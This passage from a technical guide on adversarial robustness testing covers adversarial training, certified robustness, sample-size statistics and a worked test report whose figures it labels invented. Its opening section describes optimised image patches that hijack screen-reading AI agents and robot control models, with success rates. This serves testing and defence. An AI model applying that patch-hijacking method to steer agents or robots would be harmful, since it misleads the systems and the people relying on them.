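3. The computer carries out the action and moves to a new state, Eₜ₊₁ = T(Eₜ, aₜ).

The attacker wants to maximise the probability that the final state meets their goal, but can't do this directly with backpropagation because neither the parser nor the computer is differentiable. *AgentHijack* therefore optimises the patch to make the model write a chosen target string, averaging the loss over a set of screenshots and several models. The patch occupies a fixed region of the screen, and its pixels must stay within an L∞ budget.

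The target string is an imperfect substitute for the action. Suppose the string is a ten-token click command, and the model assigns nine tokens a probability of 0.99 but assigns one digit of the screen position only 0.4 and a wrong digit 0.5. The average loss per token is 0.10, yet the click lands in the wrong place. A tester therefore has to run the whole loop and check the computer's final state.

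*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that Wu et al. attacked web-browsing agents with imperceptible changes to less than 5% of a page's pixels and succeeded 67% of the time. In some configurations, the attack succeeded more often when the agent reviewed its work or explored several courses of action, because each extra step gave the altered pixels another chance to mislead it. This result covers particular agents and settings, so it doesn't show that extra reasoning always reduces robustness. Still, a tester should repeat the attack whenever a team changes how the agent plans, even if the underlying model stays the same.

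### Robots that follow instructions

A robot control model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Many different movements can lead to the same result, and the robot may recover from a bad one when the next image arrives. A large error in one predicted movement is therefore weak evidence that the attack works, so the main score has to be whether the robot completes its task.

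*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested patches on a real robot, with 50 runs of each task under each condition.

| Task | Failures without the attack | Failures with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 28% | 88% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 42% | 92% |

With 50 runs, each figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points, which is much smaller than the differences. The attacker needed to observe only the beginning of a run, but also needed some information from inside the model, such as which parts of the image it attends to. The study therefore doesn't cover attackers with no access to the model's internals, and it covers only two physical tasks.

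Some of those failures may come from having any patch in the scene. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured this effect by including an ordinary patch as a control in a white-box test of another attack. The robot model failed 23.5% of the time with no patch, 39.5% with the ordinary patch and 100% with the optimised one. The presence of a patch accounts for 16 percentage points of the increase, and the optimised pattern for about 60. In a demonstration, a real robot arm stopped when the printed patch entered the camera's view, resumed when the patch was gone, and stopped again when it returned. Adding and removing the patch within one run is a useful check because the lighting, the objects and the robot's starting position stay the same.

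An attack can make a robot fail its task without causing the specific failure the attacker intended. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) distinguishes general disruption from control over which object the robot mishandles, and designs its patches to disrupt the handling of one chosen object. It tested them on five robot control models across four sets of tasks and reports that they also worked on models other than the one used to compute them. To distinguish targeted control from general disruption, a tester needs scenes with several objects and a record of which ones the robot handled correctly.

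## Repairing a model by training on attacks

Adversarial training is the most widely studied repair for a model that fails these tests. It trains the model on attacked images and recomputes the attacks as the model learns. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it has raised the best robust accuracy on RobustBench from 44.04% to 73.71%, while an undefended model scores 0%. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, usually lowers clean accuracy, and protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

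### The training loop

Adversarial training tries to solve the min-max problem from the section on PGD:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

To do so, Mądry and colleagues alternate between attacking the images and updating the weights:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current weights, from a random starting point within the budget.
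3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Backpropagate to the weights, treating the attacked images as fixed.
5. Update the weights and return to line 1.

They used seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. They did not restart the attack within a batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up in training.

### Why the gradient at the attacked image is usable

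Backpropagation in line 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and can change when they do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when exactly one perturbation gives the highest loss, because the gradient of the worst-case loss is then the ordinary gradient with that perturbation held fixed.

Suppose a model has one weight w, and its loss under a perturbation δ is wδ − δ²/2. At w = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, which gives a loss of 0.5. If w rises to 1.1, the worst perturbation becomes δ = 1.1 and the loss rises to 0.605. Keeping δ = 1 would give 0.6, so nearly all of the increase comes from the change in w, and the change in δ adds only 0.005.

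Neural networks don't meet all of the theorem's conditions. Common components such as ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) create kinks where the loss has no gradient, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on one. A more serious problem is that PGD finds only a local maximum. The theorem then applies only to allowed perturbations near that maximum, so the update works against the attack PGD found but isn't guaranteed to work against a stronger one elsewhere.

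Training on a worst-case perturbation can also raise the worst-case loss when two perturbations tie for worst. Suppose their losses are 1 + w and 1 − w, which are equal at w = 0. Training on the first lowers w to, say, −0.1, which cuts the first loss to 0.9 but raises the second, and therefore the worst case, to 1.1. Mądry and colleagues state that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, but they prove only that a step along the gradient raises it. When perturbations tie, the second claim does not imply the first.

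The method works in practice anyway. In their experiments, the loss on attacked images fell steadily on both datasets, and the finished networks resisted attacks stronger than those used in training. A falling training loss is not enough evidence of robustness, because it measures progress only against the attack used in training. For example, their wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

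### How strong the training attack has to be

Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a ten-step attack adds ten pairs of passes to the one that ordinary training needs. Total computation rises slightly less than elevenfold, because some passes take less work than others. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the operations in one training update with a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss, which compares the model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

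| Part of the update | Computation, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Output on the clean image, for use in the attack | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps | 20 |
| Outputs on the clean and attacked images, for the training loss | 2 |
| Backpropagation to the weights from both outputs | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** |
| Ordinary training update | 3 |

The update therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The attack's backward passes take half as much computation as those in training, because the attack needs a gradient for the pixels but not for the weights.

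Fewer PGD steps can be enough for most of the training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an ImageNet network in two stages, a long one on small images and a short one on full-size images. They varied the number of PGD steps in each stage and tested the resulting networks against 20-step PGD.

| Steps in the long stage | Steps in the short stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
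|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

Using three steps throughout gave no more robustness than using them only at the end. Halving the images' width and height also cut the computation in the long stage by three quarters and lowered accuracy under attack by two points.

Training entirely with one-step attacks risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness, though recent methods can avoid it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small CIFAR-10 network, with no collapse in four runs. In its comparison, only a multi-step method scored higher, and that method takes several times as much computation.

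Training on an attack that is too weak can also fail to make a model robust. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained language models that classify text, for example as spam or ordinary messages, and aimed to reduce the success rate of a gradient-guided attack to 10%. Larger models reached this target with less defence computation relative to their original training. When the training attack only tried random tokens, no model reached the target.

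### Lost clean accuracy and the TRADES loss

The wide CIFAR-10 network in Mądry's experiments had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many patterns that help on ordinary images are fragile. Adversarial training probably lowers clean accuracy by teaching the network to rely less on these patterns.

Papers on robust models seldom report how much the defence lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The next table includes only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published score for an ordinary model with the same architecture.

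| Test | Models | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models depends heavily on which models are compared. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model has 93.68% clean accuracy, which is only 1.1 points below the leaderboard's undefended example but 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier that Bunzel lists. The first comparison understates the accuracy lost to the defence, because the leading model is much larger than the undefended one and was trained on far more images. A team deciding whether to deploy a robust model should compare it with the model they would otherwise use.

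The TRADES loss, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It has two parts:

cross-entropy on the clean image + β · max over allowed δ of KL(clean output, attacked output).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The first part rewards correct answers on ordinary images, the second penalises outputs that change under attack, and β sets the balance. Suppose two models give the correct one of two classes these probabilities:

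| | Clean image | Attacked image | Cross-entropy | KL | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.092 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Training with β = 1 favours Model A, which is more confident on the clean image, while β = 5 favours Model B, which is steadier.

On RobustBench, the original TRADES model has 53.08% robust accuracy and 84.92% clean accuracy, compared with 44.04% and 87.14% for Mądry's model. TRADES is therefore about nine points more accurate under attack, but about two points less accurate on clean inputs. Both models use the same architecture, although other training settings may have contributed to the difference.

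Raising β doesn't always make a model more robust. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues tried five values of β on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.31% to 70.69%. Earlier work had found that β = 5 worked best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that dominate the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so developers need to tune β for each architecture.

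### Robust overfitting

If adversarial training goes on too long, the model's accuracy on attacked training images can keep rising while its accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall. This is called robust overfitting. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which the developer holds back some training images, attacks them after every epoch, and keeps the weights that did best on them. Wu and colleagues describe a leading method that holds back 1,024 images and attacks them with 40-step PGD. The held-back images need to be separate from the test set, since picking the best of many versions on the test images would inflate the final score.

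More training data also helps, even if it is synthetic. Wu and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with images from a diffusion model and measured accuracy under 40-step PGD.

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Synthetic images improved both measures by about 17 points. The gain would probably be smaller for a convolutional network, because vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data. Wu and colleagues also used the last version of each network instead of stopping training early, so overfitting had its full effect on the 0% row.

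Label smoothing is a remedy that takes less compute. It moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, which discourages the network from becoming extremely confident. In Wu's tests, a setting of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 70.52% to 71.07%.

### Networks too small to learn

Adversarial training can require a larger network than ordinary training. To classify an image correctly under every allowed change, the network must give the same label to the whole box of images around it. A straight line that separates two groups of points may cut through the boxes around them, in which case the network needs a more complicated boundary.

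Mądry and colleagues started with a very small MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Even the small networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label.

Training settles there because a network that can't resist the attack gets a lower loss by ignoring the image. If it gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, whatever the image, its loss is 2.3 and no attack can raise it. If it uses the image and an attack pushes the correct digit's probability down to 1%, its loss is 4.6.

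A network that gives every image the same label has an attack success rate of zero, because no perturbation changes its answers, but its clean accuracy is only about 10% on a ten-class dataset. The usual remedy is a larger network. In Mądry's CIFAR-10 tests, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

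### Progress on the leaderboard

Most of the later gains on CIFAR-10 came with more data, larger networks or both. The next table shows how the best known robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES) changed over time, based on RobustBench's April 2026 snapshot.

| Year | Main ingredients | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | PGD training (Mądry) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
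| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model still ranked first in April 2026 because MeanSparse's higher AutoAttack score did not hold under an adaptive attack. But attacks within the budget succeed on 21% of the images that the leading model classifies correctly before the attack.

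At the 2025 AAAI conference, Wu and colleagues reported a higher score that is not on the leaderboard. Their vision transformer, which has 302 million weights, reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy after 10,000 epochs of training on a mixture of real images and 50 million synthetic ones. The same design had reached 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs, so longer training accounts for much of its lead.

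On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench has only 42.66% robust accuracy at the same attack budget. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, up from 59.6% for the best earlier model in their comparison, with 83.9% clean accuracy. The ImageNet attack budget is half as large, at 4/255, and their network had a billion weights and trained on more than five billion image samples.

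### What more computation could achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this progress can go. They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack. If the synthetic images were statistically identical to real ones, the formula would be

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

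where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The small exponents make progress slow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Doing both takes about 370 times as much computation.

The last term, 0.48, remains however large the network and the dataset become. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own models:

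accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

A loss of 0.48 gives a robust accuracy of 89.8%, so they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They also put human performance near 90%, and estimate that matching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billionth as many.

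The 90% figure is the top of a range. With one of the best image generators in the study, the remaining loss is 0.56, which corresponds to 84% on the same line. A second version of the formula gives a remaining loss of 0.52 even for perfect images, or about 87%. These figures are extrapolated from models with less than 75% accuracy under attack, and are based on WideResNets and the training methods of 2024. A better architecture or training method could change the constants in the formula.

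The formula is more reliable for choosing how to use a given amount of computation, because Bartoldson and colleagues tested that use directly. It implied that the previous record model was too large for the number of images it was trained on. They used the same total computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images, and the smaller network scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Their own record model has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million samples, counting repeats, drawn mostly from 300 million different synthetic images.

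### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

By definition, an adversarial example keeps its correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether this was still true of the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that fooled their record model. AutoAttack had produced these images from test photographs. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled each one and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

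An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of these, the network and a majority of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect turned the image into one of a different animal or vehicle. In the rest, people could not make out a clear object.

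The researchers' figure of about a tenth comes from a different calculation. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and added the average number that the three people got right among the other 2,629. This gives a human accuracy of 90.46%. Removing the 727 invalid images from the test raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

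Even in a study this small, a few clear cases are enough to show that a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, and that a perfect score on this test is the wrong goal. The percentages are much less certain. Three colleagues who knew that the images had been attacked are a poor sample of human vision, and people with more practice might do better. Their results also imply that they mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. However, the study also assumes that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, which probably overestimates their accuracy.

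Bartoldson and colleagues note that the human figure closely matches the plateau in their formula. The match is weak evidence that invalid images cause the plateau, because one number depends on an untested assumption and the other could as easily have been 87%. The two also measure different things. The plateau describes networks facing attacks computed against those same networks, while the people saw images designed to fool one particular network.

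The share of invalid images also depends on the model. A weak model fails after changes that people hardly notice, so its adversarial images usually still match their labels. An attack on a robust model also has to change the features that people use to recognize the image. Testers of a robust model should show a sample of the successful adversarial images to people who haven't seen the labels, and report how many still look like the original class.

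Attacks used in training can also make images ambiguous to people. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that could be either a dog or a horse after an ordinary ten-step training attack. Training on that picture with the label "horse" teaches the network to give a confident answer where people would hesitate.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training helps most against the attacks the model was trained on. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against perturbations of up to ε = 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks slightly exceeded that limit.

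That network's first layer shows why. It used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters only compared each pixel with a threshold and output zero for anything darker. If the threshold is 0.5, a black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 still gives zero, but one raised to 0.6 does not. Mądry's team built such filters into a network by hand without adversarial training, and PGD fooled that network on every test image.

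The thresholds also cast doubt on one of the network's better results. The network kept fairly good accuracy under PGD attacks with an L2 budget of 4.5, enough to turn 20 black pixels white. But a filter that outputs zero for dark pixels also gives them a gradient of zero, as rounding does. PGD may therefore have missed L2 attacks that push a few pixels over the threshold, and an attack that doesn't use gradients would be a better test.

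Robustness can carry over from one norm to another, though unevenly. Wang and colleagues trained their largest ImageNet network only on L∞ attacks and then tested it with AutoAttack in three norms.

| Norm | Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4/255 | 71.0% |
| L2 | 2 | 70.4% |
| L1 | 75 | 46.7% |

The L1 budget lets an attacker change 75 pixel values from black to full brightness, which the training attack could never do. The scores for different norms also depend on the budget sizes, so the near-equal results for L∞ and L2 don't mean the network is equally robust to both in general.

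Patches exceed the L∞ budget by even more, and in the *DorPatch* tests, training at 8/255 helped less as the patches grew. A team that expects sticker attacks has to train on patches or use a certified patch defence, then test the repaired model with newly computed patches.

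## Turning the scores into a defensible claim

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more errors. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because, as in the patch tests, it counts only images that the model labels correctly and for which a certificate rules out any successful attack within the stated limits.

### A model with both bounds

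RobustBench lists both figures for a small CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). At ε = 8/255 the network has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy. On 10,000 test images, that works out as follows:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 5,527 |
| Right at first, wrong under AutoAttack | 1,209 |
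| Right under AutoAttack, but without a proof | 40 |
| Proved robust | 3,224 |

The true robust accuracy on these images therefore lies within a 0.40-point range, with only 40 images undecided. The measurement is very precise, but the classifier is poor, with a clean accuracy of 44.73%, barely above the 44.04% that Mądry's network achieves under attack.

For most models the gap is much wider. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe an adversarially trained network with 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. They put its certified accuracy at about zero because their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are weak evidence, since a verifier that could prove robustness for a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. A missing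 proof also doesn't mean an image is vulnerable. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models that weren't trained for certification.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate can guarantee that a confidently wrong model will stay wrong. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting a certified answer only if it is correct.

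### Certifying by bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, the range of each number in the network. The image is certified if the correct class's lowest possible lead over every other class is above zero.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, treats every range as independent, which can make the final range too wide. Suppose one input x can vary from 0.4 to 0.6. The first layer computes a = 2x and b = x, and the correct class leads by a − b − 0.3. This lead equals x − 0.3, so it never falls below 0.1 and the model is robust. Interval propagation only records that a is at least 0.8 and b is at most 0.6, so its lowest possible lead is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, and it can't certify the image. Tighter methods keep track of how a and b depend on x, and would find the minimum of 0.1 here.

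Complete verifiers, such as the exact solver that checked PGD's results on MNIST, go further by splitting the problem into smaller cases. Their worst-case running time grows exponentially, so testers set a time limit, which leaves many images undecided. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that a shorter limit can be enough. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced one method's total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing the set of best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy.

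Developers can make proofs easier by training for them. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by bound propagation. Melis and colleagues combined it with adversarial training and got these results:

| Data and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
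| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

SortNet, a specialised architecture, does better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy. The best attack-tested model on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% clean accuracy, so a team that requires a proof at this budget currently gives up about 39 percentage points of clean accuracy.

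Progress at 8/255 has been slow. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain interval training, which dates from 2018, reaches 35.28% certified accuracy, only 0.56 points below their new method. Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled. They report that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. Their own results were consistently worse when they tuned on separate images, so published scores are probably too high.

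A proof also depends on the software that produces it. Talluri notes that the SoundnessBench project found bugs in three established verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose organisers run every verifier on standard hardware to compare speed and scale.

### Certifying by randomised smoothing

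Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that decides by vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large an L2 change the vote can withstand:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a cautious lower estimate of the winning label's share of the votes. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. For example, if a flat decision boundary lies 2.21 standard deviations from the image, 98.65% of the noisy copies stay on the correct side. By the theorem, no boundary of any other shape with the same share of votes can come closer to the image.

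Jung and Szyller use σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10. Suppose the classifier labels 9,900 copies "cat". The observed share is 99%, and we can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least about 98.65%. The certified radius is then 0.25 × 2.21 = 0.55. If the lower bound on the share falls below 50%, the classifier abstains.

Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower estimate is 99.93% and the radius is 0.80, the largest these settings allow. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows L2 changes of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so these settings can't certify any image at that budget. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

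The formula uses only the winner's share and assumes that every other vote could go to one rival. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, gives a version that also uses an upper estimate q of the runner-up's share:

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With q = 1 − p, this reduces to the first formula.

These certificates apply to the vote, so the deployed system has to use the vote too. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the time this takes is the method's main weakness. The guarantee is also probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence per image, an average of up to about ten in 10,000 test images could be given too large a radius.

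### Current results for L2 certificates

A third approach builds the limit into the network. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the scores can't change by more than L times the change to the input, where L is fixed. If the top score leads the next by m, no L2 change smaller than m / (L√2) can alter the label. This bound is the certified radius, and computing it takes a single pass through the network. With L = 1 and a lead of 1, it is about 0.71.

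Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to networks with up to two billion weights.

| Method | Data | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 ≈ 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
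| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.5 | – | 49% |

The 81.7% is for a far smaller budget than the attack-tested scores at 8/255, which are all lower. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 36/255 moves each value by less than one brightness level. On ImageNet, smoothing certified more images in 2019 than LipNeXt does now, and at a larger radius, but its guarantee is only probabilistic and it needs many passes per image. Smoothing has since improved. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification, and raises certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

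According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks, because attention layers have no fixed limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes. Teams testing the vision-language models described earlier will therefore mostly have to rely on attacks.

### How many images are enough

Both bounds describe the images in the test set. To make a claim about other images of the same kind, the tester has to add sampling error. For a measured share p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin is about

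±1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Near 50% accuracy, this gives:

| Test images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 250 | ±6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

For the certified network with the 0.40-point gap, sampling error adds about 0.9 points at each end. Its robust accuracy on new images of the same kind is probably between 31.3% and 33.6%, so the choice of test images contributes more uncertainty than the undecided images do.

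Running the attack again doesn't reveal this error. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and the scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.02 points. Every run used the same images, so that spread reflects only the randomness in the attack. If the attack is weak, adding more images only gives a more precise estimate of a score that is too high.

### Comparing two models image by image

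Small differences between models are easy to overinterpret. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports a gain of two percentage points in accuracy on unattacked images, measured on 250 ImageNet images. That gain amounts to five images, and the margin of error on each score could be as large as six points.

Overlapping margins don't prove that two models are equally good, though. If both models face the same images, the hard images lower both scores, and the comparison depends only on the images where one model is right and the other wrong. Suppose Model A survives the attack on 520 of 1,000 images and Model B on 500. The same totals can arise in very different ways:

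| | Only A is right | Only B is right | Chance of a split this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 30 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Second case | 260 | 240 | about 40% |

The first case is strong evidence that A is better, while the second could easily be chance. Statisticians call this calculation McNemar's test. A tester should therefore save the result for every image along with the totals. The new method's 0.56-point lead over plain interval training is 56 images out of 10,000, and nobody can tell how much that lead means without the image-by-image results.

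### Robustness to one kind of attack says little about others

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included L1, L2 and L∞ changes, colour shifts, changes to the compressed JPEG data, and "elastic" distortions that bend the image by moving its pixels slightly.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under each attack by that of a small network trained specifically against that attack. A model with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the small network has 60%. The best average score of any model across all the attacks was 67.76. When they took each model's lowest score instead, the best result was 3.30.

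A score of 3.30 means that at least one attack cut even this model's accuracy to 3.3% or less, because the specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so every model tested did worse than guessing against the attack that hurt its accuracy most.

Part of this result comes from the strength of the attacks. The L∞ budgets went up to 0.1, about three times the 8/255 that developers normally train for, so the worst case was often much stronger than the attacks a model had been trained to resist. The type of attack also mattered, with pixel-moving attacks generally the hardest. The best average score against elastic attacks was only 38.48. In separate experiments, extra synthetic training images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, mainly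 because of elastic attacks.

A report should therefore give a separate score for each type of attack, and count the images that survive all of them. If 60 of 100 images survive an L∞ attack and 60 survive an elastic one, anywhere between 20 and 60 could survive both. A certificate also covers only one type of change. For example, a proof for L2 changes of up to 0.55 doesn't cover a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel.

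### A worked report

The bank from the section on threat models could report its worst-case test of the cheque reader as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Digit classifier, version 3, adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 |
| Attacker's goal | Make the classifier read a digit as a higher one |
| Access | Weights and gradients |
| Allowed changes | L∞ change of at most 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
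| Test images | 5,000 random digits from 0 to 8, not used for training or tuning; 4,950 read correctly before the attack |
| Attacks | AutoAttack; PGD aimed at each higher digit, with margin loss, 200 steps of ε/80 and 20 restarts |
| Pass mark | PGD succeeds on no more than 5% of digits read correctly before the attack |

| Budget ε | Correct under every attack, out of 5,000 | Read as a higher digit under PGD, out of 4,950 |
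|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 94.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 90.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.4 | 41.0% | 45.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checks for masking | PGD beat FGSM at every budget; query and transfer attacks found no errors that PGD missed; doubling the steps added 0.1 points |
| Labels after the attack | Clerks who had not seen the labels read 97 of 100 successful L∞ images as the original digit |
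| Patches | A 5 × 5 pixel patch (3.2% of the image), placed by the attacker, made the classifier read 31% of 1,000 digits as higher ones; random patches did so for 2% |
| Certificate | None |
| Not tested | L2 changes, rotations and shifts; pen marks on paper; the phone's camera and cropping; the complete app and the clerk's review |

In one sentence, the claim would be that with full access to the model and L∞ changes of at most 0.3, the strongest attack tried made version 3 read 4.0% of correctly read digits as higher ones (95% sampling range 3.5% to 4.6%), but small patches succeeded on 31%, and nobody has tested marks on real cheques.

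The model passes the L∞ test only provisionally, because PGD succeeded on 198 digits and a better attack that succeeded on 50 more would push the rate above 5%. The patch result matters more to the bank, because a small dark mark is much closer to what a fraudster with a pen could add.

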